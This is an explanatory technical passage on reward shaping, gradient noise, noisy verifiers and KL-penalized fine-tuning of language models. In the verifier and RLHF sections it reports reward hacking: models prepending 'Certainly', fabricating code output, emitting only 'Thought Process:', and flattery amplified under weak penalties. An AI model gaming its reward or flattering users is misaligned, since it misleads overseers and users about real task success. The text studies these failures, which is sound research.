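As the detour example showed, the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) cancel along every path. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the discounted sum of these terms over an episode is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this method and proved that it preserves the optimal policies. It also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policies in some environment.

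Shaping changes learning because many algorithms update their estimates after every step, long before these terms have cancelled. Q-learning is the standard example. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

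where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions in s′. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the shaped reward and starts from some table Q. The other receives the original reward and starts from Q(s, a) + Φ(s). For the second learner, the bracket is

r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

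which is exactly the first learner's bracket. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amount, so they always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state. Learners that choose actions by comparing the values within a state, as nearly all do, therefore behave identically. For Q-learning, then, the answer to Turner's question is that shaping changes the learner's first guess about how good each state is, and rescaling the reward does not.

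A corridor example shows how much an agent's initial estimates can matter. The corridor has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and an exit to the right of state 9 that gives a reward of 1. The agent can move left or right, except in state 0, where a wall forces it to move right. All its estimates start at zero, and when two actions look equally good, it chooses between them with equal probability. Every reward is zero until it first reaches the exit, so its estimates stay at zero and it wanders at random.

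Let T_k be the average number of steps that a random walk takes to get from state k to the next state on the right. T₀ is 1. From any later state, the walk succeeds at once half the time, and otherwise it has to come back from one state further left and try again:

T_k = 1 + ½(T_k₋₁ + T_k), so T_k = T_k₋₁ + 2.

The ten averages are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and they add up to 100, so the first episode takes 100 steps on average. Likewise, a corridor of length L takes L² steps. After the first episode, Q-learning has a useful estimate only for state 9, and each further episode extends the useful estimates back by one state. The second episode therefore takes 82 steps on average and the third takes 66. In total, the agent needs about 420 steps before it walks straight to the exit.

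When the reward is shaped with Φ equal to minus the distance to the exit and γ = 0.99, moving from state 0 to state 1 earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and moving back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single try in each state is enough to give the right action a higher estimated value. The first episode takes 19 steps on average, and from the second on the agent goes straight to the exit. An agent without shaping does just as well if its estimates start at −10 in state 0, −9 in state 1 and so on.

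Constants have a similar effect, although they drop out of exact gradients. In a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward at γ = 0.99 amounts to raising all initial Q-values by 100. Every action the agent tries then turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to ones it hasn't tried. Adding 1 has the opposite effect, and the agent tends to stick with the first actions it takes. Wiewiora cites earlier results that finding a goal can take exponentially long when the initial values are too low, but only polynomially long when they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

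Even a perfect Φ can fail if the initial estimates don't suit it. Ideally, Φ equals the optimal value of each state, because every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tests this choice on a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning found a good path quickly when all estimates started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or at −1. When the estimates start at 1, the agent has to test every action because each turns out worse than estimated, while at −1 the first action it tries looks like an improvement even if it leads the wrong way.

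They propose adding a constant to Φ that cancels the mismatch. If r is the usual reward per step and Q₀ the initial estimate, the constant should shift each step's reward by (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. In Mountain Car, where an agent must rock a car out of a valley and loses 1 point per step, the formula gives a shift of about 1. Of the shifts they tested, the agent solved the task reliably only with 0 and 1, and 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, which pays 1 point per step for balancing a pole, every positive shift they tried ruined learning. The constant leaves the policy ranking unchanged only if Φ stays zero where episodes end, which makes the final step's reward absorb the whole shift. In some of their grid runs, that led the agent to keep returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

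### Where shaping helped and where it failed

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes Laud and DeJong's older explanation that shaping can speed up learning by reducing the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward. In the corridor, shaping by distance cuts this number from ten to one for an agent in state 0.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved a speed-up for an algorithm that gives itself a bonus for trying rare actions. Their shaping function is a rough estimate of each state's optimal value, and the true value is at most β times the estimate. The algorithm uses this function to set the size of the bonuses and to cap its own value estimates. It soon stops trying any action whose capped value is still worse than the best alternative, and so stops visiting states that only such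 actions can reach. The main term in the bound on lost reward then depends on the number of remaining states rather than the total number. In simulations, the gain was large in a maze where the agent started in the middle and half the corridors led away from the goal. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. But the theorem doesn't cover ordinary shaping, because the algorithm never adds the shaping function to the reward.

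The most detailed evidence on ordinary shaping with a neural network comes from 160 runs by Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient method with a critic, to train agents that could see only a small part of a 9-by-9 grid. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separated the agent from its goal. They compared no shaping with shaping by two potentials, one based on the shortest safe path to the goal and the other on the straight-line distance. Their main measure was the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over all of training.

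| Lava task | No shaping | Shortest path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, 7-by-7 view | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Average success, 5-by-5 view | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Early deaths in lava, 7-by-7 view | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| Early deaths in lava, 5-by-5 view | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

The shortest-path potential helped because the agents' main problem was finding the gap, and it led them there. Its advantage over no shaping was clearer with the smaller view than with the larger one, where it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential pointed the agents at the lava and brought no detectable gain.

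The extra deaths happen because Φ must be zero where an episode ends and both potentials are negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava brings an immediate reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping terms still add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so death is never optimal, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet.

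The same shortest-path potential did harm in an easier task with a wall instead of lava. With the 5-by-5 view, three of ten shaped runs never learned to reach the goal, while all ten unshaped runs did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting, which gives the agent a small reward for every step it spends far from the goal. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed. The critic may also explain the failures, though they did not test this. If it predicted the original return minus Φ, the shaping terms would cancel out of every update, much as in Wiewiora's proof. But Φ depends on the agent's position on the full map, which an agent with a small view can't see. Reward normalization is another possible cause. Their software divides rewards by a running estimate of their scale, so a large shaping term can shrink the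 reward for reaching the goal.

*RECREG* (2026), a study of safe learning, tested an automatic form of potential shaping in a small grid world. The shaping made one algorithm slightly unstable and left it with a suboptimal policy. With a variant of Q-learning, the agent ended up with the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

Despite these problems, dropping the subtraction of Φ(s) and rewarding only progress is no safer. In the corridor, an agent that gets 1 for every step right and loses nothing for a step left can collect points forever by walking back and forth. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this in 1998, according to Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Khabibullaev and Dandekar included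 such a bonus as a control, and no agent learned either task in the 20 runs that used it.

### Best-of-n depends only on the order

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them, such as a logarithm or a cube, doesn't change which response it picks. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt.

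The distribution of the kept responses is therefore the same too. Without ties, the probability of keeping response y is

P(score ≤ R(y))ⁿ − P(score < R(y))ⁿ,

where R(y) is the score of y and P refers to a single draw from the base policy. If A, B and C each have probability 1/3 and n is 4, best-of-n returns A 80.2% of the time, B 18.5% and C 1.2%. These numbers are the same for the rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0), although the two rank policies differently. A model trained to imitate the kept responses would learn from the same data under either reward.

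To preserve the ranking of responses, the function must be strictly increasing, since clipping can turn a clear winner into a tie. It must also apply to the final score. Suppose a trainer adds the scores from two reward models. One response scores 3 and 0, and another scores 1 and 1, so the first wins by 3 to 2. Taking the square root of each score before adding gives 1.73 and 2, so the second response wins, even though each model's ranking is unchanged.

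## How noise separates rewards with the same ranking

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged, but it can have a large effect on an estimate of the gradient. To estimate it, a trainer samples a response y from the current policy π and computes

g = R(y) ∇ log π(y),

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. The average of g over all possible responses is the exact gradient. A single sample can be far from that average. If all rewards are positive, every sampled response becomes more likely, including the bad ones. The good ones win only because they get a slightly larger push, and it can take many samples for that difference to show.

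### Two rewards with the same gradient

Suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad action, and one parameter, the logit θ, gives the good action the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇ log π is 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one. When p is one half, these are 0.5 and −0.5. Now compare a reward of 1 and 0 for the two actions with a reward of 101 and 100:

| Rewards | g if the action is good | g if the action is bad | Mean | Standard deviation |
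|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 101 and 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | 50.25 |

Averaging N samples divides the standard deviation by √N, so the second reward needs about 40,000 (201²) samples to match the precision of one sample under the first. Even an average of 100 samples under the second reward points in the wrong direction 46% of the time, which never happens under the first.

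With one sample per step and a learning rate of 0.1, one step with the first reward either leaves p at 0.5 or raises it to 0.51. With the second reward, that step raises p to 0.994 if the policy samples the good action and lowers it to 0.007 if it samples the bad one, after which it will rarely sample the good action again. A much smaller learning rate would prevent this, but training would take far more steps.

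*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) argues that variance doesn't explain everything. Rewards of −100 and −101 also give gradient estimates with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 50.25. But they push the policy away from whatever action it has just tried, while the earlier pair with a large positive offset pushes the policy towards it.

### What a baseline removes

The standard fix is to subtract a baseline b from the reward before multiplying. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled action. In the example, the baseline contributes −0.5b half the time and +0.5b otherwise, which averages to zero. If b is the average reward, 0.5 for one reward function and 100.5 for the other, then both actions give a gradient estimate of 0.25 under either reward and the noise disappears. At other values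 of p some noise remains, but it is the same for both rewards.

A trainer has to estimate the average reward, and the estimate may be poor. In the example, a baseline that is off by d gives a standard deviation of d/2. Suppose the baseline is a running average that starts at zero and closes 1% of the remaining gap with each sample. With rewards of 101 and 100, it is about 37 too low after 100 samples, which gives a standard deviation of about 18. After 500 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.3, but the early, noisy steps may already have determined which action the policy prefers.

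A baseline shared between prompts can fail permanently because the added constant may differ from prompt to prompt. If the constant is 0 for one prompt and 100 for another, the average of 50 is 50 too high for the first and 50 too low for the second, so each keeps a standard deviation of 25.

Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids both problems. The leave-one-out method samples G responses and uses the average reward of the other G − 1 as the baseline for each. An added constant raises the reward and the baseline equally, so it cancels. GRPO's baseline is the average of the whole group, which includes the response's own reward, so it depends on the response being scored. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the gradient estimate by (G − 1)/G, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026).

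*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient has unbounded variance with or without a baseline. But using the state's value as the baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which lets the policy converge to the optimum.

The three changes that preserve the policy ranking thus affect noise differently. Multiplying the reward scales signal and noise alike. Constants and shaping add noise that a good baseline can remove. Redistribution adds noise that it can't. Suppose the good action pays either 101 or −99, with equal probability, instead of always paying 1. The average is still 1, but even with the ideal baseline of 0.5 the standard deviation is now 35. (Gradient noise is not the same as reward variance, which measures how widely a reward spreads the responses that the policy is likely to give.)

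### Verifiers that make random mistakes

Automatic checkers add noise of this last kind. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks each answer, and the model earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the verifier randomly rejects a share e1 of correct answers and accepts a share e2 of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − e1 on average and a wrong one e2, so

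expected reward = e2 + (1 − e1 − e2) × true reward.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses this formula to compare verifiers. Statisticians call the factor k = 1 − e1 − e2 Youden's index. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so k was 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so k was 0.50.

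As long as k is positive, the noisy reward is a positive multiple of the true one plus a constant, so it ranks policies the same, but the signal is weaker. If e1 is 0.3 and e2 is 0.2, correct answers earn 0.7 on average, wrong ones earn 0.2, and k is 0.5. For a model that is right half the time, the expected gradient in the two-action example then falls from 0.25 to 0.125. With the average reward as baseline, a perfect verifier would give exactly 0.25 on every sample, while samples from the noisy one have a standard deviation of 0.215. It takes about 300 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the expected gradient. If e1 is 0.5 and e2 is 0.4, k falls to 0.1, a fifth of its previous value, and the same relative precision takes about 9,800 samples, 33 times as many.

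GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the noisy rewards are still zeros and ones and have almost the same spread as before. A trainer who knows the error rates can subtract e2 from each reward and divide by k. *Noise-corrected GRPO* builds a training method on this kind of correction. The correction restores the expected gradient but also magnifies the noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

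If e1 + e2 is one, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so all policies have the same return and the expected gradient is zero. If the sum is above one, the ranking reverses. For instance, when both rates are 0.6, correct answers receive 0.4 on average and wrong ones 0.6, so training makes the model worse.

The formula also assumes the same error rates for every prompt. If k differs between prompts, the verifier scales their rewards by different factors, which can reverse the ranking of two policies, as in the earlier two-prompt example. Answering everything correctly is still optimal as long as k is positive on every prompt.

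### Training with random errors

In theory, random errors should only slow training down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with exact average updates in *Rate or Fate?* and found that the share of wrong answers shrinks to zero whenever k is positive. But the slowdown can be large. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² after t steps, so a tenfold reduction takes about three times as many steps. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the same reduction takes ten times as many steps.

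Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when k was positive and fell when it was negative. The kind of error mattered too. Gupta and Joshi report that at a k of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. In the theory, k determines where training ends up, but it doesn't fully determine the score after a limited run.

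Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for all answers to 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although k was still 0.4.

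Other experiments found losses that more training or more samples didn't easily repair. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues lost 3.0 to 4.7 points on a coding task when they reversed the rewards of 10% of individual answers. In the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, and they left out a standard safeguard against large updates. Restoring it recovered about 6 points. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested "rate, not fate" directly on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It added random errors to the rewards for school mathematics problems and increased the number of answers per prompt, but the gap in accuracy persisted.

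These results don't refute the theory, which assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, a weaker signal changes even the final policy, because the penalty doesn't shrink along with the signal.

### Errors that depend on the response

If a verifier's mistakes depend on what the response looks like, the formula no longer holds, because the model can change how often they occur. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and 1% of its responses are wrong but contain a word that the verifier always accepts. The verifier also rejects 20% of correct answers at random and makes no other errors. It accepts only 2% of wrong answers, so k is 0.78 and the verifier looks good. But always using the word earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.8 for always answering correctly. As the model learns to use the word, nearly all its wrong answers contain it, so e2 approaches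 1 and k falls to −0.2.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with a perfect verifier and introduced one kind of error at a time. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers that used a common formatting mark also mostly delayed learning, since the models learned to avoid the mark.

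Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models soon earned full reward for almost every answer. By about step 50 the rewards barely differed, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. When the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly worked out the sum correctly. When the word was "python", they wrote code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier.

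The harm depended on how often the model used the word at first and on how much more reward it earned by using it. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer led to collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides led only to a plateau, despite its strictly higher error rate.

Wrong answer keys are another source of such errors. If the key contains a mistake that the model often makes, the verifier rewards the mistake and rejects the correct answer. Earlier work had found that training on keys that were supposedly all wrong lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports in a blog post on research by Zhu and Kang that many of those keys were actually correct, and that training on more carefully checked wrong keys lowered accuracy by over 9%.

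The verifiers people use in practice make both harmless and harmful errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of the three model families, and accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. Language models acting as judges have failed much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became just "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it. They conclude that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, which behaves unusually under noisy rewards.

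### Random rewards that raised accuracy

Training can improve a model even when the reward carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. This corresponds to e1 = e2 = 0.5, so all policies have the same expected return. Yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Accuracy also rose when 70%, 30% or 0.1% of responses were rewarded at random, although the speed varied. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

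Much of the gain came as Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to write code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. Rewarding the word "python" directly also raised this model's accuracy, whereas rewarding the same word ruined the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. The effect of a reward error therefore depends on what the model already does well.

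Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, and clipping limits how far the policy moves during those steps. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of one) has changed by about 20% in the direction of the push, GRPO stops pushing it. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 therefore gets no upward push beyond 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. They argue that, as a result, updates from random rewards tend to strengthen what the model already does often. When they removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, although individual runs went up or down by chance.

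Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute changes in accuracy under random rewards to the algorithm. On the same model, accuracy stayed flat with two methods that follow the policy gradient more closely than GRPO does, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a test with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, but a plain policy gradient had no such bias.

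*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary random part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs are stronger evidence than this calculation, which doesn't rule out the clipping explanation by itself because a small bias can add up over many steps while random changes largely cancel.

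They propose instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. This explains why such a model might lose little, but it doesn't explain why the model would improve, since the average push towards correct answers is still zero. They did see gains outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

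Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement, and random rewards made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorized answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. Chen and colleagues object that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have been trained on the test problems, didn't gain much. But their Llama result doesn't rule out memorization, because they report signs that both the original Llama model and its teacher were trained on MATH-500.

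Part of the gain may also reflect a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardized evaluations, and found that the papers significantly under-reported the models' scores before training. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without genuine improvements in capability. One of their tests supports this, since making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

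## How a KL penalty turns reward size into behaviour

When two rewards differ only in scale, adjusting the learning rate or training for longer can usually make them produce the same policy. Under a KL penalty this no longer works, because the penalty for moving a given distance from the base policy doesn't grow with the reward. A larger reward therefore justifies a larger move, and the best policy depends on the reward's scale however long training lasts.

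### The best policy under a penalty

For one prompt, let q(y) be the probability of response y under the base policy and p(y) its probability under the trained policy. With a penalty of weight β, the trainer maximizes

sum of p(y)R(y) − β × sum of p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)),

where both sums run over all responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Since R(y) equals β ln exp(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

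β × sum of p(y) ln[q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / p(y)].

The products q(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

p*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the only optimum.

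Mathematicians call p* an exponential tilt of q. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics and appeared in control theory in 2005 and 2007, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For two responses y and z,

p*(y)/p*(z) = q(y)/q(z) × exp[(R(y) − R(z))/β],

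so every 2.3β of extra reward multiplies the odds by ten. In the earlier summary example, the base policy writes the accurate summary half the time, the scores are 2 and −1, and β is 1. The best odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, which means an accurate summary 95% of the time. This policy nets 1.36 after the penalty, slightly more than the 1.33 of the 90% policy.

### What cancels and what does not

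Adding a constant c to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies each product, and therefore Z, by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels. Multiplying the scores by a factor a has the same effect as dividing β by a, because only the ratio R/β enters the formula.

The same reasoning covers tasks with many steps. Potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and redistribution doesn't change returns at all. The penalty depends only on the policy, so neither change affects which policy is best. Scaling can change which policy is best because it enlarges the returns but not the penalty.

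Skalse and colleagues proved that, for two closely related kinds of policy, two rewards produce the same policy only if some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one reward into the other. The first kind, a Boltzmann-rational policy, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(A/β), where A is the return lost by taking that action once instead of the best one, written as a negative number. The second kind, an entropy-regularized policy, maximizes the return plus a bonus for randomness. This bonus is a KL penalty whose base policy makes all actions equally likely. Any other base policy q that gives every action some probability can be reduced to this case by adding β ln q to the reward at each step. Both rewards receive the same addition, so the theorem still applies. Skalse and Abate compare this result with the one for policy rankings, which also allows scaling.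 Scaling is therefore the only change that preserves the ranking of policies but alters the best policy under a penalty.

A KL budget removes the effect of scale. The best policy within a budget is also an exponential tilt, with β set so that the divergence equals the budget. (If the budget is large enough to allow the unrestricted maximum, no tilt is needed.) For the summaries, the earlier budget of 0.368 nats corresponds to a β of 1.37 with the original scores and 13.7 with scores ten times as large.

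A noisy verifier weakens the reward just as scaling it down does. If random errors reduce the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.5, the optimum changes as if β had doubled. For a model that starts out right half the time, with β at 0.25, accuracy at the optimum falls from 98% to 88%. GRPO cancels any rescaling of the rewards by dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, but the penalty on each prompt then acts as if its weight were βσ. The penalty therefore weakens as the model's answers to that prompt become more uniform.

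### Three responses under a penalty

The earlier rewards for responses A, B and C show how much these effects can matter. Suppose the base policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, and β is 0.25. Under the reward (1, 0.8, 0), the products are 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55 for A, 0.19 × e^3.2 = 4.66 for B and 0.80 for C. Dividing by their total, 6.01, gives the first of these optimal policies:

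| Reward for A, B, C | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 1.05 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 2, 1.6, 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.72 |

All three rewards rank the responses in the same order, but the most likely response is B under two of them and C under the third. The base policy favours B over A by 19 to 1. A reward difference of 0.2 multiplies A's odds against B by only 2.2, while a difference of 0.8 multiplies them by 24.5.

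The rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (2, 1.6, 0) also rank all policies identically, but doubling the reward cuts the share of the worst response from 13% to about 0.6%. Under a KL budget of 1.05 nats, both rewards would lead to the policy in the first row, while the reward (1, 0.2, 0) would give about (0.36, 0.23, 0.41). A budget removes the effect of a reward's scale but not of its curvature, meaning the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Neither affects best-of-n, which with n = 4 returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.04, 0.55 and 0.41 under all three rewards.

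As β approaches zero, all three policies converge on always answering A, at a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this concentration on the highest-reward responses in general. The β at which A reaches a 95% share depends on the reward. It is about 0.12 under (1, 0.2, 0) and about 0.034 under (1, 0.8, 0). In the second case, B's share rises and then falls as β shrinks.

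The effect of a weaker penalty can even change direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a few rare responses with very high scores can dominate the tilted policy. For example, suppose half of a model's responses correct a user's mistake and score 1. The other half flatter the user and score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 3. At a β of 1, the best policy flatters 30% of the time, less than before. At a β of 0.25, it flatters 97% of the time, even though flattery scores only 0.03 on average. (A later section covers reward errors with heavy tails, where extreme scores are common enough to defeat the penalty altogether.)

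In some training runs, β is too small for the optimum to matter much. At the optimum, DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 would multiply the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, even before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Replacing the reference model during training weakens the penalty further, since tilting twice with the same β is the same as tilting once with β/2. In such runs, the number of training steps limits the policy more than the penalty does.

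### Where a learned reward gets its size

Reward models usually learn the size of rewards from comparisons by assuming that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the formula for noisy choices described earlier. Under this formula, the difference between two responses' rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. A 90% preference corresponds to a difference of 2.20 and a 99.9% preference to 6.91.

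These numbers measure how consistently raters agree, not how much better a response is. Raters might unanimously prefer a response that merely fixes a typo. Errors in the data also change the gaps. Accidentally swapping a tenth of the labels lowers the 90% preference to 82% and the 99.9% preference to about 90%, which shrinks the learned differences to 1.52 and 2.19. The order stays the same, but the larger difference shrinks by a factor of 3.2 and the smaller one by only 1.4, so the errors change the curvature as well as the scale.

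Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the comparisons also leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. This constant is harmless under a KL penalty. They add that two reward models can agree on every comparison and still lead to different policies, because the penalty's effect depends on the rewards' numerical values. This complicates repairing a reward model. Subtracting a bias, such as a preference for long answers, also changes the overall size of the reward, so training on the old and new rewards with the same β compares two different penalty strengths.

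*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, makes the choice of curvature explicit. Its objective, ΨPO, is the average of Ψ(P) minus a KL penalty, where P is the probability that raters prefer the model's response to a competing one and Ψ is any function that never decreases. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) restates the main special cases. If Ψ(P) is the log-odds of P, ΨPO becomes the standard objective for training on human feedback. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If Ψ(P) is P, the method is called IPO.

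The log-odds reward grows much faster than IPO's as a preference nears certainty. At a β of 1, raising P from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's odds by 10 under the log-odds and by 1.009 under IPO. A unanimous preference has infinite log-odds, which no finite penalty can offset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this as IPO's case against DPO, but objects that IPO's penalty can also fail when there are too few comparisons to determine a single best policy.

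### Reshaping the reward on purpose

Since comparisons alone don't settle the curvature, some researchers choose it deliberately. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the policy they want. Ideally, the model would respond as the base policy does when one keeps only its good responses, so p(y) should be proportional to q(y) times the probability that y is good. By the tilting formula with β = 1, the reward must then be the logarithm of that probability. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response with score r_ref. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives the log-sigmoid reward

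u = ln[1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))].

u rises one for one with the original score r well below the reference, and flattens out above it. Compared with a response that beats the reference 99% of the time, one that beats it 99.9% of the time has 10 times the odds under the original reward, but only 1.01 times the odds under u. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such responses, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify its errors.

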